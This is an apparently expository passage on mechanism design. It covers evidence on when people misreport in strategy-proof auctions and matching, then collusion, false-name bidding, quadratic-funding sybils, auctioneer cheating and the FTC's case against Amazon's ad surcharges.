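Passing the test doesn't guarantee that people will find the right strategy either. In any chess position where White can force a win, the winning plan is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other plan can end better. Real players often miss it, even in endings that computers have solved. A multiple-choice mathematics exam also passes the test, since each question has a correct answer whatever the other candidates write.

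Pycia and Troyan dealt with the chess problem by limiting how far ahead people need to look. A mechanism is *one-step simple* if, at each turn, a participant can justify the honest move with a plan that covers only that move and the next. The worst result of this short plan must be at least as good as the best result of moving differently now, whatever the participant does later.

At a price of 60, Ben can plan to accept 61 and quit at 62. He either wins at 61 and gains 19, or gains nothing, so he does at least as well as he would by quitting now. When the price reaches 62, he makes a new plan of the same kind. By repeating this, he stays until 80 without ever planning that far ahead. In chess, by contrast, he may need to see many moves ahead to find a forced win.

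### How much feedback explains

Bidders in an ascending auction, unlike those in a sealed one, watch a price clock, bid live and see rivals drop out. Only live bidding matters for Li's definition of when honesty is obviously the best strategy. In late 2017 economists in Berlin repeated Li's auctions and added three formats to measure the effects of these features separately, with 64 to 72 subjects in each format.

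One new format collected sealed bids and then replayed them on a clock, with the computer dropping each bidder out at the price they had bid. Another did the same and also showed how many bidders remained. The last was a live ascending auction that did not show how many remained.

After the first three rounds, the replay alone accounted for about half of the difference in errors between sealed and ascending auctions. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40 per cent, and live bidding for 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In the ordinary sealed auction, about 40 per cent of subjects' bids eventually exceeded their values by more than a euro, while the share stayed below 20 per cent in every other format.

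This is a serious challenge to Li's account of experienced bidders, but it applies less to people who use a mechanism once. In the first round, before any feedback, bids were on average 12 to 15 euros away from values in the sealed formats and 6 to 10 euros away in the live ones. After one round of practice, bids in the replay formats were as close to values as bids in the live formats had been in the first round. If live bidding is impractical, a few practice rounds with a replay may therefore provide much of the same benefit.

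In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) found a case where an obviously strategy-proof rule didn't help at all. Pairs of subjects divided 20 units, which we can think of as hours of tutoring. Each subject had a preferred number of hours and lost a point for every hour above or below it.

The intended rule divides 20 hours between two people. If both want more than 10 hours, or both want fewer, each gets 10. Otherwise, the person whose request is closer to 10 gets exactly that, and the other gets the rest. If Ana wants 17 hours and Ben wants 5, for example, Ben gets 5 and Ana gets 15. Each of the 160 subjects played one of four versions.

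| Version | Procedure | Pairs that reached the intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Both report at the same time | 49% |
| Sequential | One reports, and the other sees the report first | 54% |
| Obviously strategy-proof | Both start at 10 hours and move an hour at a time until someone stops | 44% |
| Live feedback | Both can see and change the reports until time runs out | 74% |

In the obviously strategy-proof version, subjects made the right choice 68 per cent of the time, while 35 per cent of reports in the direct version were honest. These rates are hard to compare, because somebody who wanted 3 hours might have to choose correctly seven times in a row in the first version, and false reports in the direct version were often harmless. For example, if both people want fewer than 10 hours, any two reports below 10 give them 10 each.

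The design may have understated the value of obviousness, because subjects knew each other's preferred hours and could guess what the other would report. Even so, the advantage of live feedback was large and appeared in all six combinations of preferences.

Live feedback has a theoretical drawback, because people who can see others' moves may respond to them in strange ways. Suppose Ana values an item at 100 and bids first in an online second-price auction, where Ben will see her bid. Ben could plan, perversely, to bid 200 if she bids more than 50 and nothing otherwise. Ana would then do better to bid 50 or less than to bid 100, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy for her.

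Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, argue that designers should often accept this drawback. They call a mechanism *as-if dominant* if it meets two conditions. First, each person has a strategy that would be dominant if the others could act only on their own private information and not on what they see. Second, when everyone plays such a strategy, nobody has a reason to switch, whatever the types are. To people who never think of plans like Ben's, the mechanism looks strategy-proof. They can also see more of what is going on, which makes bad strategies easier to spot.

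The condition also limits openness. eBay shows earlier losing bids but hides the amount of the leading one. If it displayed Ana's bid of 100, Ben, who values the item at 80, would know that he couldn't win at a profit. He would then have no reason to bid 80, although his bid would have set the price.

Nagel and Saitto draw on earlier experiments by other researchers, in which more open versions of several mechanisms worked better even though they no longer had a dominant strategy. They advise against openness where people need privacy. They also warn that it can help bidders collude when the same bidders meet repeatedly, as in government procurement.

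### Applicants who turned down scholarships

Laboratory subjects play for small sums and have only minutes to learn the rules, so they might behave more carelessly than people choosing a career. Researchers usually can't check this, because only applicants know their true preferences, but they could for graduate psychology programmes in Israel.

In 2014 these programmes began filling places through a clearinghouse that used a version of deferred acceptance, in which applicants do best to rank places honestly. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two options separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came without conditions, and for master's students they were worth about $2,000 to $23,000 a year.

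Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered a funded one. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

The instructions are probably not to blame. The organisers told applicants repeatedly, in emails and on the website, that a false list could only hurt them. They kept the lists secret and set no limit on their length. The website also warned anyone who ranked only some of a programme's places.

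A few applicants might have had a private reason to refuse funding, but a general dislike of scholarships can't explain 24 of the 289 lists that included two or more such programmes. Those 24 lists ranked the funded place higher at one programme but not at another.

The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since this test detects only one kind. It would miss an applicant who put a less attractive programme first. Surveys also miss many cases. Of 53 people who had made the scholarship mistake and answered a telephone survey, only 29 admitted it, and 17 denied it.

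Applicants whom no programme wanted were twice as likely to make the mistake. The 2021 published version of *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* also links misreporting to weaker applicants. This pattern limits the damage, because many of these applicants would not have won a scholarship anyway.

Shorrer and Sóvágó found the same behaviour in Hungarian college admissions, where some students ranked an unfunded place above the identical funded one. Richer students did this more often, which had the unintended benefit that more of the aid reached students who needed it.

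In one survey of 579 American medical students, 17 per cent said that the list they had submitted to the residency match was not their true order of preference. Only 5 per cent gave strategy as the reason, and the others cited reasons such as family, location or a mistake, so the 17 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by giving students preferences that the researchers could check. In 2017 they recruited 1,714 medical students from 25 schools, just after the deadline for the real match. The students ranked five imaginary residency programmes, which paid $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50 in gift cards. The researchers used the same procedure as the real match and gave students links to its training materials.

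Of these students, 23.3 per cent failed to rank all five programmes in order of value. They earned $18.20 on average, while the rest earned $22.80. Some of that difference was due to luck, because the researchers had assigned test scores at random, and students with low scores both misreported more and had worse chances.

Distrust of the operator doesn't explain much, since 97 per cent trusted the matching programme to run its procedure honestly. Advice seems to matter more, though its effect depended on the source. After allowing for other differences between students, those who had read the programme's website were 10 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, while advice from fellow students made no difference. But students chose where to look for advice, so careful students may have been more likely both to read the website and to rank honestly.

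### Mistakes or fear of disappointment

Some economists suspect that many of these lists are not mistakes. *Loss-averse* people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If they measure losses against what they had hoped for, they risk disappointment by listing a long shot first. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, and separately Meisner and von Wangenheim, have used this idea to explain misreporting in strategy-proof mechanisms.

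Suppose Chloe values school A at 100 and school B at 50. She is sure of a place at B and has a one-in-ten chance at A. Listing A first is worth 55 to her on average, not counting her feelings about the result.

Nine times in ten she gets B. She had a 10 per cent chance of A, which is worth 50 more to her, so she feels a loss of 5. One time in ten she gets A. She had a 90 per cent chance of B, which is worth 50 less, so she feels a gain of 45. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain are each 4.5. But if losses count two and a half times as much as gains, the net effect is a loss of 11.25 − 4.5 = 6.75. This reduces the value of the honest list from 55 to 48.25, so she does better to leave out A and have 50 for certain.

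With these weights, Chloe would leave out A whenever her chance of getting it was below one in three. Loss aversion therefore fits the finding that weaker applicants misreport more. It also fits Li's prize games, because a player who picks in turn already knows which prizes are left and so doesn't risk disappointment.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested a related prediction: if people misreport to manage their expectations, reminding them of those expectations might change what they report. They asked a randomly chosen half of their students where they expected to match and reminded them of the answer as they wrote their lists. The reminder had no significant effect. The test is not decisive, because the other students presumably had expectations too.

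Some Israeli applicants said they left out the scholarship because their chances of getting it were slim, which could reflect either misunderstanding or loss aversion. Others said they wanted to improve their chances of admission, which is a misunderstanding, because leaving out the scholarship doesn't help anyone get in. Misunderstanding is probably the larger cause, but the evidence doesn't rule out loss aversion.

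A better explanation can correct a misunderstanding of the rules, but it won't help somebody who understands them and wants to avoid disappointment. Advising that person to list A first would make them worse off by their own standards. Letting people choose in turn should help in both cases.

### Explaining the rules better

The proof that applicants can safely be honest under deferred acceptance relied on each student's menu, the set of schools open to them, which their own list can't change. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested whether this idea also helps people who have never seen a proof.

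Each of 542 people received one of five descriptions and training based on it. None of the descriptions advised anyone to be honest. Participants then ranked four prizes in ten rounds of deferred acceptance against three computerised players. Afterwards they answered 18 questions about whether a different ranking could have got them a better prize and how best to play.

| Description | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
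|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| How deferred acceptance works, step by step | 56% | 56% |
| How it works, using menus | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu principle alone, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the ordinary step-by-step description worked out the result of an example correctly on the first try. But they scored hardly better on the questions about honesty than people who had learned almost nothing. People given the best description were told that the other players' rankings and the priorities determine a menu of prizes, and that they would get the prize on it that they had ranked highest. They were not told how the computer finds the menu.

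Even this description changed people's behaviour much less than it improved their understanding. One reason is that people who scored below roughly 75 to 80 per cent on understanding ranked honestly about half the time, whatever their exact score. Those above that level mostly did so 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An explanation therefore has to get people over that threshold to change their behaviour, and one that raises the average score may still leave most of them below it.

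The subjects in such experiments are usually students, but parents choose schools. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Participants earned £55 for a seat at their first choice and £2 for one at their last, and each submitted a single list.

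The parents faced one of three rules: deferred acceptance, its efficiency-adjusted version, or a *rank-minimising* rule, which ignores priorities and minimises the sum of the ranks people gave to the places they were assigned. Only deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.

| Rule | Parents who ranked honestly | Average position of the school they got | Parents with justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|
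| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 2.84 | Fewest |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 29% | 2.74 | 29% |
| Rank-minimising | 23% | 2.35 | About half |

Students under deferred acceptance were honest 22 per cent of the time, and parents were honest no more often. Most people understood the instructions, since 88 per cent passed quizzes on them. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to be honest, whereas Rees-Jones and Skowronek had found the opposite among medical students.

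The parents' figures look worse than the others partly because the test was strict. Anyone who swapped two of the seven schools counted as dishonest, even if they had no chance at either. The experiment may also have missed real differences between the three rates, because with 108 parents under each rule it could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. An earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, in which students played 20 rounds with full information, found 67 per cent honesty under the efficiency-adjusted rule and 44 per cent under deferred acceptance.

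The choice of rule changed the effect of misreporting. Under deferred acceptance, a false list never got a parent a better school and seldom changed the result. Under the other two rules, false lists changed the result significantly more often and harmed more of the people who submitted them. This benefit is smaller than the one economists promised Boston, where the hope was that parents would stop strategising, but it still matters to families who will try to outwit the system whatever officials tell them.

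Some participants may in future be computer programs. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act for five applicants and five institutions in simulated markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries. Matchings were generally more stable and efficient when a clearinghouse made them than when the models negotiated freely. The models also reported preferences honestly much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version. But their honesty didn't always follow the theory, since they were sometimes no more honest under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which isn't. The researchers gave the models their preferences, so the simulations don't show how well a model would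 learn what a real family wants.

### Testing a design before launch

Suppose a city plans to assign school places by deferred acceptance and wants to know whether parents will use it well. The evidence suggests the following procedure.

1. **Look for a version that people can play one step at a time.** If every school uses the same lottery order, families can simply choose in turn from the places that are left. A seller with one item can use an ascending auction. The city needs the remaining steps if its schools have different priorities, because a stable rule then generally can't be obviously strategy-proof.

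2. **Recruit the people who will use the system.** Give each parent a payment for each school, so that the honest list is known, and let them submit one list without feedback if that is what they will do in reality. Assign parents at random to different descriptions of the rules, including the leaflet the city would otherwise have sent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in honesty from 25 to 35 per cent, the city needs about 330 parents for each description.

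3. **Ask about consequences as well as steps.** A parent who can explain how schools reject applicants may still think that a popular first choice is a wasted one. A better question is "If you had put school A first and been rejected, would your chance at school B have been lower?" Count how many parents get nearly all such questions right, because a higher average may change nothing.

4. **Measure the harm.** For each parent who misreported, run the assignment again with their honest list and everybody else's list unchanged. If Ben listed B above A but had no chance at A, he lost nothing. If 200 of 330 parents misreport and only 10 of them would have got a better school, the city has much less to worry about than if 80 would have. It should also check whether the losses fall mainly on poorer families.

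5. **Find out why people misreport.** If those who misreport also fail the questions, rewrite the description or offer practice rounds that replay the result. If they answer correctly and still leave out schools they like, they may be avoiding disappointment. The city could then test a version in which families see provisional results and can revise their lists before a deadline. It would have to check that families don't use what they see to coordinate or to hold back their real lists until the last minute.

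6. **Keep checking after launch.** Real preferences are hidden, but some choices reveal a mistake, as the Israeli scholarships did. A city could look for families who left out a school that offered the same programme at the same site with free transport and listed the version without it. The share who do so is a minimum estimate of misreporting. If it rises from one year to the next, the city should find out what advice parents are getting, and from whom.

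## Guarding against collusion, false identities and a dishonest operator

Strategy-proofness protects a designer against manipulation by one person acting alone, as long as the operator keeps to the rules. It doesn't cover two people who coordinate their reports, one person who reports under two names, or an operator who alters the outcome after seeing everyone's reports. Li notes that the model assumes nobody can send another participant money after the mechanism ends, or throw a brick through their window. If people can do such things, they often have no dominant strategy.

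### Bidding rings

A *bidding ring* is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with one another. Suppose again that Ana values an item at 100, Ben at 80 and Chloe at 50, and that Ana and Ben form a ring.

Under the second-price rule, Ben stays out and Ana bids 100 as usual. She beats Chloe and pays 50 instead of 80, and she can give Ben half of the 30 saved. Ben can't profit by breaking the agreement, because to win he would have to pay Ana's bid of 100 for an item worth 80 to him. The ring is therefore self-enforcing, except that Ben has to trust Ana to pay him.

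Under the first-price rule, the ring saves money only if Ana lowers her own bid, say to 51, which is enough to beat Chloe. But then Ben can secretly bid 52 and gain 28, nearly twice his share of the savings. Ana knows this, so she has to bid more, which shrinks the savings. A ring works as well in an ascending auction as in a second-price one, because Ana can see Ben break his word and outbid him at once. The economist Marc Robinson drew this comparison in 1985.

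A ring also has to find out which member values the item most. In the 1990s a ring of stamp dealers in New York did this by holding a private auction, called a knockout, before each public sale. The winner bid for the whole ring, and the other members shared a payment that depended on their knockout bids, which gave them a reason to exaggerate those bids. The economist John Asker studied the records of more than 1,700 of these knockouts and found that the ring often bid too high in the public sale as a result. Dealers outside the ring lost about as much as the sellers did.

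Bids can reveal collusion. Sylvain Chassang and colleagues found that in Japanese public procurement, very few losing bids came close to the winning one. If companies were really competing, those that rarely faced a close rival bid would have reason to ask for slightly more, since they would still win almost as often. The gap makes sense if the losers have agreed to lose and bid well above the chosen winner to make sure it wins.

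The simplest defence against collusion is a reserve price. If two bidders with values spread evenly from 0 to 100 collude in a second-price auction without a reserve, the seller earns nothing. With a reserve of 50, the seller earns 37.5 on average, because at least one bidder values the item at 50 or more three times out of four. Without collusion, the same reserve raises average revenue by only 8.3. A seller who suspects a ring should therefore care much more about the reserve than Bulow and Klemperer's theorem suggests, because an extra bidder who joins the ring adds little revenue. Sealed first-price bids also help, especially if the same bidders seldom meet, because bidders who meet regularly can punish a cheat at the next sale.

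### Bids that carry messages

Bidders in an ascending auction for several items can collude without meeting. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of mobile spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction, where each new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10 per cent. Only two companies, Mannesmann and T-Mobil, were serious contenders. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10.

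Adding 10 per cent to 18.18 million gives 20 million, so Mannesmann was using the odd figure to propose that T-Mobil take the first five blocks at 20 million and leave Mannesmann the other five at the same price. T-Mobil did so, and the auction ended after two rounds. According to Klemperer, one of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but that Mannesmann's first bid was "a clear offer". Each company could see that if it bid for the other's blocks, the other would retaliate and both would pay more.

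Bidders can also use their bids to threaten rivals. In an American spectrum auction in the 1990s, U.S. West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning and in which U.S. West had shown no interest. McLeod gave up on Rochester and raised its bids to win back the Iowa licences, so the threat cost U.S. West nothing.

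The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, which leaves no spare digits for a code. Sellers can also hide who made each bid, since a threat works only if its target knows who made it. But ascending auctions are meant to let bidders learn from prices and one another's bids, so hiding information removes part of the reason to use them. A menu also wouldn't have stopped the German companies if it had let Mannesmann bid a little less on half of the blocks, because with two strong bidders and ten identical blocks, an even split was easy to see. A high reserve price or a final round of sealed bids would probably have worked better.

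### Colluding under VCG

The VCG mechanism charges each winner the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Suppose Ana offers 10 for items A and B together, while Ben values A at 4 and Chloe values B at 4. If everyone bids honestly, Ana wins both items and pays 8. Ben and Chloe can do better by exaggerating their bids together, though neither would gain by exaggerating alone.

| Ben's bid for A | Chloe's bid for B | Winner | Ben's gain | Chloe's gain | Seller's revenue |
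|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Ana | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | Ben and Chloe | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | Ben and Chloe | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When both bid 10, Ben pays nothing because his presence doesn't reduce the total value the others get. According to the bids, they would get 10 without him, and they still get 10 with him, from Chloe's item. Chloe pays nothing for the same reason. The seller gets nothing for a pair that Ana would have bought for 8, and the items go to people who value them less than she does.

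This agreement is also self-enforcing. Once Chloe bids 10, Ben gets his item free whether he bids 4 or 10, so he gains nothing by going back on the deal. Each of them still runs a risk, because whoever exaggerates alone pays 6 for an item worth 4. A ring at a single-item auction has to include the strongest bidders to work, but here two bidders who ought to lose can win by colluding.

### One bidder, two names

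Ben doesn't need Chloe if he can pretend to be two people. Suppose he values each item at 4 and the pair at 8. He loses to Ana's bid of 10 if he bids honestly under his own name. If he instead enters as two companies, one bidding 10 for A and the other 10 for B, he wins both and pays nothing, for a gain of 8. He also avoids the risk in the table, since he controls both bids.

In a second-price auction of a single item, bidding under a second name is useless, because the extra bid can only raise the price the bidder pays. VCG is also safe if the items are substitutes for every bidder, but a seller can rarely be sure of that in advance. Ben could exploit VCG because Ana would accept only the pair. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no auction with voluntary participation can always allocate packages efficiently and also give bidders no reason to use false names.

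The seller can protect itself by offering the pair as one lot in a second-price auction. Bidders then gain nothing by using extra names, but the lot may go to the wrong people. If Ben valued A at 9 and Chloe were a real bidder who valued B at 9, Ana would still win the pair with her bid of 10, although it is worth 18 to Ben and Chloe together. Governments selling spectrum have a better remedy, since they can demand large deposits and check who owns each company. A website that sells to anyone with an email address can't do this as easily.

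### Fake donors and bought donors

False names are a bigger threat to quadratic funding than to auctions, because the funding formula rewards the number of donors. A project receives the square of the sum of its gifts' square roots, and the subsidy covers the difference between that amount and the gifts themselves. Someone who gives 100 to their own project gets no subsidy, but if they split it into 100 gifts of 1 from different accounts, they get a subsidy of 9,900 and their original 100 back. A fixed matching pool limits the sponsor's loss, but the fake gifts then reduce the matching money that other projects receive.

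A project can also pay real people to donate. If it offers 100 people 2 each to donate 1, it spends 200, gets 100 back as gifts, and has a claim on 9,900 in matching funds. Outsiders can unintentionally create the same temptation. In 2022 Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, gave free tokens to several groups of users, including addresses that had donated through Gitcoin. Anyone who had spread small gifts over many addresses profited, so donors who hope for another handout have a reason to do the same, whatever they think of the projects.

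Gitcoin's analysts looked for clusters of accounts that behaved alike and excluded those accounts' gifts from the matching calculation. Their counts are a poor measure of the true amount of cheating, since they cover only detected accounts, and people who share a cause can look like one person with many accounts.

The platform also made accounts harder to fake. It started by asking for an account on the software site GitHub, then gave extra matching to donors who verified a phone number or proved their identity in other ways. In 2022 it introduced Passport, which combines evidence such as old social media accounts and past activity into a score. Fake donors are still possible, but each one takes more effort or money to create. The organisers have to choose a minimum score, and setting it high turns away genuine newcomers.

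Another defence changes the subsidy formula, which adds up, over every pair of donors, twice the square root of the product of their gifts. A hundred accounts giving 1 each make 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds 2, which gives the 9,900. In 2019 Buterin suggested reducing the subsidy from a pair the more its two donors support the same projects. That subsidy is multiplied by M/(M + s), where M is a number the organisers choose and s is the sum, over all projects, of the square root of the product of the pair's gifts to each project.

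If M is 1, no pair can bring in more than 2. A hundred fake accounts that gave 100 each would claim 990,000 under the original formula, but about 9,800 under this one. The maximum total still grows with roughly the square of the number of accounts, so the formula works best alongside identity checks. It also gives less matching money to real neighbours who support the same local causes, as does Miller and colleagues' replacement formula.

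Secrecy helps prevent bribery, because a project won't pay for a donation it can't confirm. Buterin proposed a system in which people encrypt their choices and can secretly cancel them later. A donor can then show a briber a choice that no longer counts, and the briber can't tell. A cryptographic proof stops the operator who runs the tally from miscounting, but the operator can still read every choice and could sell the information.

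### Invented bids

The operator of a sealed second-price auction is usually the only one who sees all the bids. If Ana bids 100 and Ben 80, the auctioneer can tell Ana that someone bid 99 and charge her 99. Ana can't detect the lie, since somebody might have bid 99, and Ben loses either way. Vickrey saw this danger in 1961 and, as PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* recounts, recommended showing the winner the second-highest bid. Showing the bid makes the fraud harder, but it doesn't stop an auctioneer who has a friend send in a real bid.

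Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, quote Jeff Purser, a Connecticut stamp auctioneer, on how easily an auctioneer can overcharge a bidder. An elderly customer who trusted the firm mailed in high bids, and Purser charged him his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was much lower. Purser's wife, who ran the business with him, was furious when she found out the day after the sale.

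Fear of such cheating is one reason sealed second-price sales are rare. In 1990 Rothkopf and two co-authors argued that an auction has to withstand both cheating and the fear of it. Even an honest auctioneer suffers if bidders are suspicious. If Ana expects to pay her own bid whatever the rules say, she will bid less than the item is worth to her, and the auction loses its main advantage, simplicity.

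An auctioneer in a first-price sale has no such opportunity. Suppose the auctioneer knows how far bidders bid below their values, works out from Ana's bid of 67 that she values the item at 100, and demands 99. Ana knows that the rules require her to pay only the 67 she bid, so in Akbarpour and Li's account she sues and wins.

### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism *credible* if its operator can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single participant could detect. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can lie to one about what another has done, and the bidders don't talk to each other.

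"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" (2020) proves that an auction earning the highest possible average revenue cannot be sealed, strategy-proof and credible at once. Among such auctions, only the first-price auction is both sealed and credible, and only the ascending auction is both strategy-proof and credible. The theorem assumes that bidders are alike, that their values are independent and meet Myerson's regularity condition, and that only winners pay.

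| Format, with the best reserve price | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In any strategy-proof auction, the price a winner pays can't depend on their own bid. If it depends on the other bids and the auction is sealed, the auctioneer can read Ana's bid first and then invent the rival bid that would charge her most. The second-price auction fails for this reason. A sealed, strategy-proof auction can prevent this only by fixing the price in advance. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best fixed price is about 58, and it earns 38.5 on average. That rule can be sealed, strategy-proof and credible, but it earns less than the best auction, which averages 41.7.

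An ascending auction discourages the auctioneer from faking bids because the auctioneer has to commit to a price before knowing whether the remaining bidder will accept it. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders, and Ben has just dropped out at 80. Ana's value is now equally likely to be anything from 80 to 100. The auctioneer could pretend that Ben is still bidding and push the price to 90, but Ana would quit half of the time, leaving the item unsold. The lie would earn 45 on average, while ending the auction honestly would earn a certain 80.

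This argument depends on the reserve price. If Ben drops out at 30 and there is no reserve, Ana's value could be anything from 30 to 100. Pretending Ben is still bidding until the price reaches 50 would earn the auctioneer about 36 on average instead of 30. An auctioneer who hasn't openly set a reserve of 50 will therefore be tempted to create one with invented bids. New York's rules allowed auctioneers to do roughly this by inventing bids below an item's secret reserve, a practice the trade calls "chandelier bidding".

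Li had earlier proved a related result. If an operator can make promises only to each person separately, and each promise covers only things that person can check, the goals it can reach are exactly those that have an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In an ascending auction, for example, Ana can check that the price never passes her limit without her consent. Staying in until the price reaches her value is her best plan even if the auctioneer has invented all her rivals, though the invented rivals may cost her money.

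The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to let bidders check on one another. In 2020, Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg designed a sealed auction in which each bidder first sends a locked version of their bid with a deposit, and everyone sees all the locked bids before anyone opens theirs. An auctioneer can still plant fake bids, but has to choose them before seeing the real ones. If a fake bid turns out too high, the auctioneer has to leave it unopened and lose the deposit. The auction is strategy-proof and credible if bidders' values don't have too many extreme outliers, but it needs two rounds and a way to publish the locked bids to everyone.

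Online advertising platforms sell billions of places a day and can't easily wait for rounds of bidding, so they have had to choose between the other two formats. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in the trade publication Digiday that some exchanges were raising their price floors after the bids had come in. Neither the buyers nor the websites had enough data to prove it. Google moved its exchange for display advertisements to first-price auctions in 2019. Search advertising mostly kept the generalised second-price rule, under which an advertiser pays just enough to hold its place above the next advertiser, and relied on the platforms to apply it honestly.

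### The case against Amazon

On 31 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon over the auctions in which brands and sellers compete to advertise beside its search results (FTC 2026, *FTC, States Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme*). Amazon disputes the allegations.

According to the FTC, Amazon told advertisers for years that the winner would pay one cent more than the next-highest bidder. The complaint, as PPC Land describes it, alleges that Amazon calculates this price but then raises it to as much as its own estimate of what the ad placement is worth, without exceeding the winner's bid. Amazon calls the estimate a "soft reserve price". The complaint quotes an Amazon scientist calling it "an invented auction participant" and a senior executive calling it a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate".

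Unlike an ordinary reserve, the surcharge is allegedly added after Amazon has the bids and knows who won, so it works like the lie about a bid of 99. The complaint compares it to *shill bidding*, in which a seller arranges fake bids to push up the price.

The plaintiffs say the practice began in late 2018 with one type of advertisement, spread to Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest type, in mid-2019 and continues today. Dina (2026), in *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable*, reports the regulators' estimate that it has cost 1.2 million advertisers more than $20 billion extra since 2019. According to the complaint, the winner paid its entire bid on 4 per cent of Sponsored Products clicks in a five-week period in autumn 2020. That share was 30 to 40 per cent in 2021, 70 per cent in 2022 and about 80 per cent in 2024, though internal reports put it between 52 and 64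 per cent in late 2023.

Advertisers who believe they will pay only one cent more than the next bid have little reason to bid much below their true value. PPC Land describes an email exchange from February 2024 in which the head of an advertising company asked whether bidding $5 against rivals at $1.50 to $2 would cost the full $5. The head of Amazon Ads replied that someone who bid $2 when the next bid was $1 would generally pay $1.01. The advertiser then wrote that he had set a $5 bid on every keyword. According to the complaint, Amazon's staff feared a "downward spiral" of lower bids if the truth came out.

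Amazon (2026) doesn't deny using soft reserves. It says that they reflect the market value of each place and are common in the industry, and that no advertiser pays more than its bid. The page where advertisers set up campaigns has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. Amazon calls the outdated training materials marginal, and says that three of the courses the FTC cites drew 1,849 enrolments in total. It also argues that advertisers adjust their bids to what they pay and sell, not to a description of the rules. By its account, average cost per click for Sponsored Products search advertisements stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 because Amazon ranks advertisements by relevance as well as price.

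Amazon calculates the savings by comparing its prices with those of an auction that ranks by bid alone, while the FTC's complaint compares them with the second-price result of the auction Amazon actually ran. Suppose a place would have cost an advertiser $6 under ranking by bid alone and $2 under the advertised rule, and Amazon charged $5. The advertiser would have saved $1 by Amazon's comparison and overpaid by $3 by the FTC's, and both figures would be correct. Only the FTC's comparison bears on whether Amazon described its rules truthfully.

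Amazon's other figures fit the FTC's account better than Amazon's own. Amazon says the average winning bid fell by half over the years when the cost per click stayed flat. If both averages cover the same advertisements, winners were paying at least twice as large a share of their bids at the end of that period as at the beginning.

The claim that descriptions of the rules don't affect bidding also seems too strong. PPC Land reports that Amazon, which buys ads in other companies' auctions, began shading its bids aggressively as soon as a large exchange switched to the first-price rule.

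### Why the averages hide it

If advertisers learn from experience, as Amazon argues, they might notice that they were paying their full bids. The economist Joshua Gans examined this in an October 2026 working paper. *Ad auction averages can hide how prices are set, research shows* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises his argument. Gans assumes that a platform uses a soft reserve and asks what an advertiser could learn from two kinds of report. One gives only the share of auctions won and the average cost. The other also identifies each win in which the charge equalled the bid.

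Suppose an advertiser bids $10 and learns that it won 100 clicks at an average of $8. The runners-up may have bid $8, or they may all have bid $6 and the platform may have charged $6 for half of the clicks and $10 for the rest. An itemised bill would distinguish the two cases, because 50 charges of exactly $10 would be correct only if the runner-up had also bid $10 each time.

An advertiser could also find out by lowering its bid to $9. If the runners-up really bid $8, it still pays $8. If the platform is adding a surcharge, half of the charges fall to $9 and the average drops to $7.50. But an advertiser that fully trusts the second-price rule has no reason to try this, since a lower bid could only lose auctions. Gans found that even a slightly suspicious advertiser may learn slowly if it is also trying to earn as much as possible. Real markets are noisier than this example because rivals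 also change their bids.

Amazon reports costs by keyword and not by click, according to PPC Land. The complaint also says that Amazon raised its surcharges most around events such as Prime Day, when high demand would explain higher prices. Gans's model undermines the argument that advertisers who watch their results closely can't have been misled about the rules, but it doesn't establish what Amazon did or how much anyone overpaid. Gans discloses earlier consulting work for Amazon on other matters.

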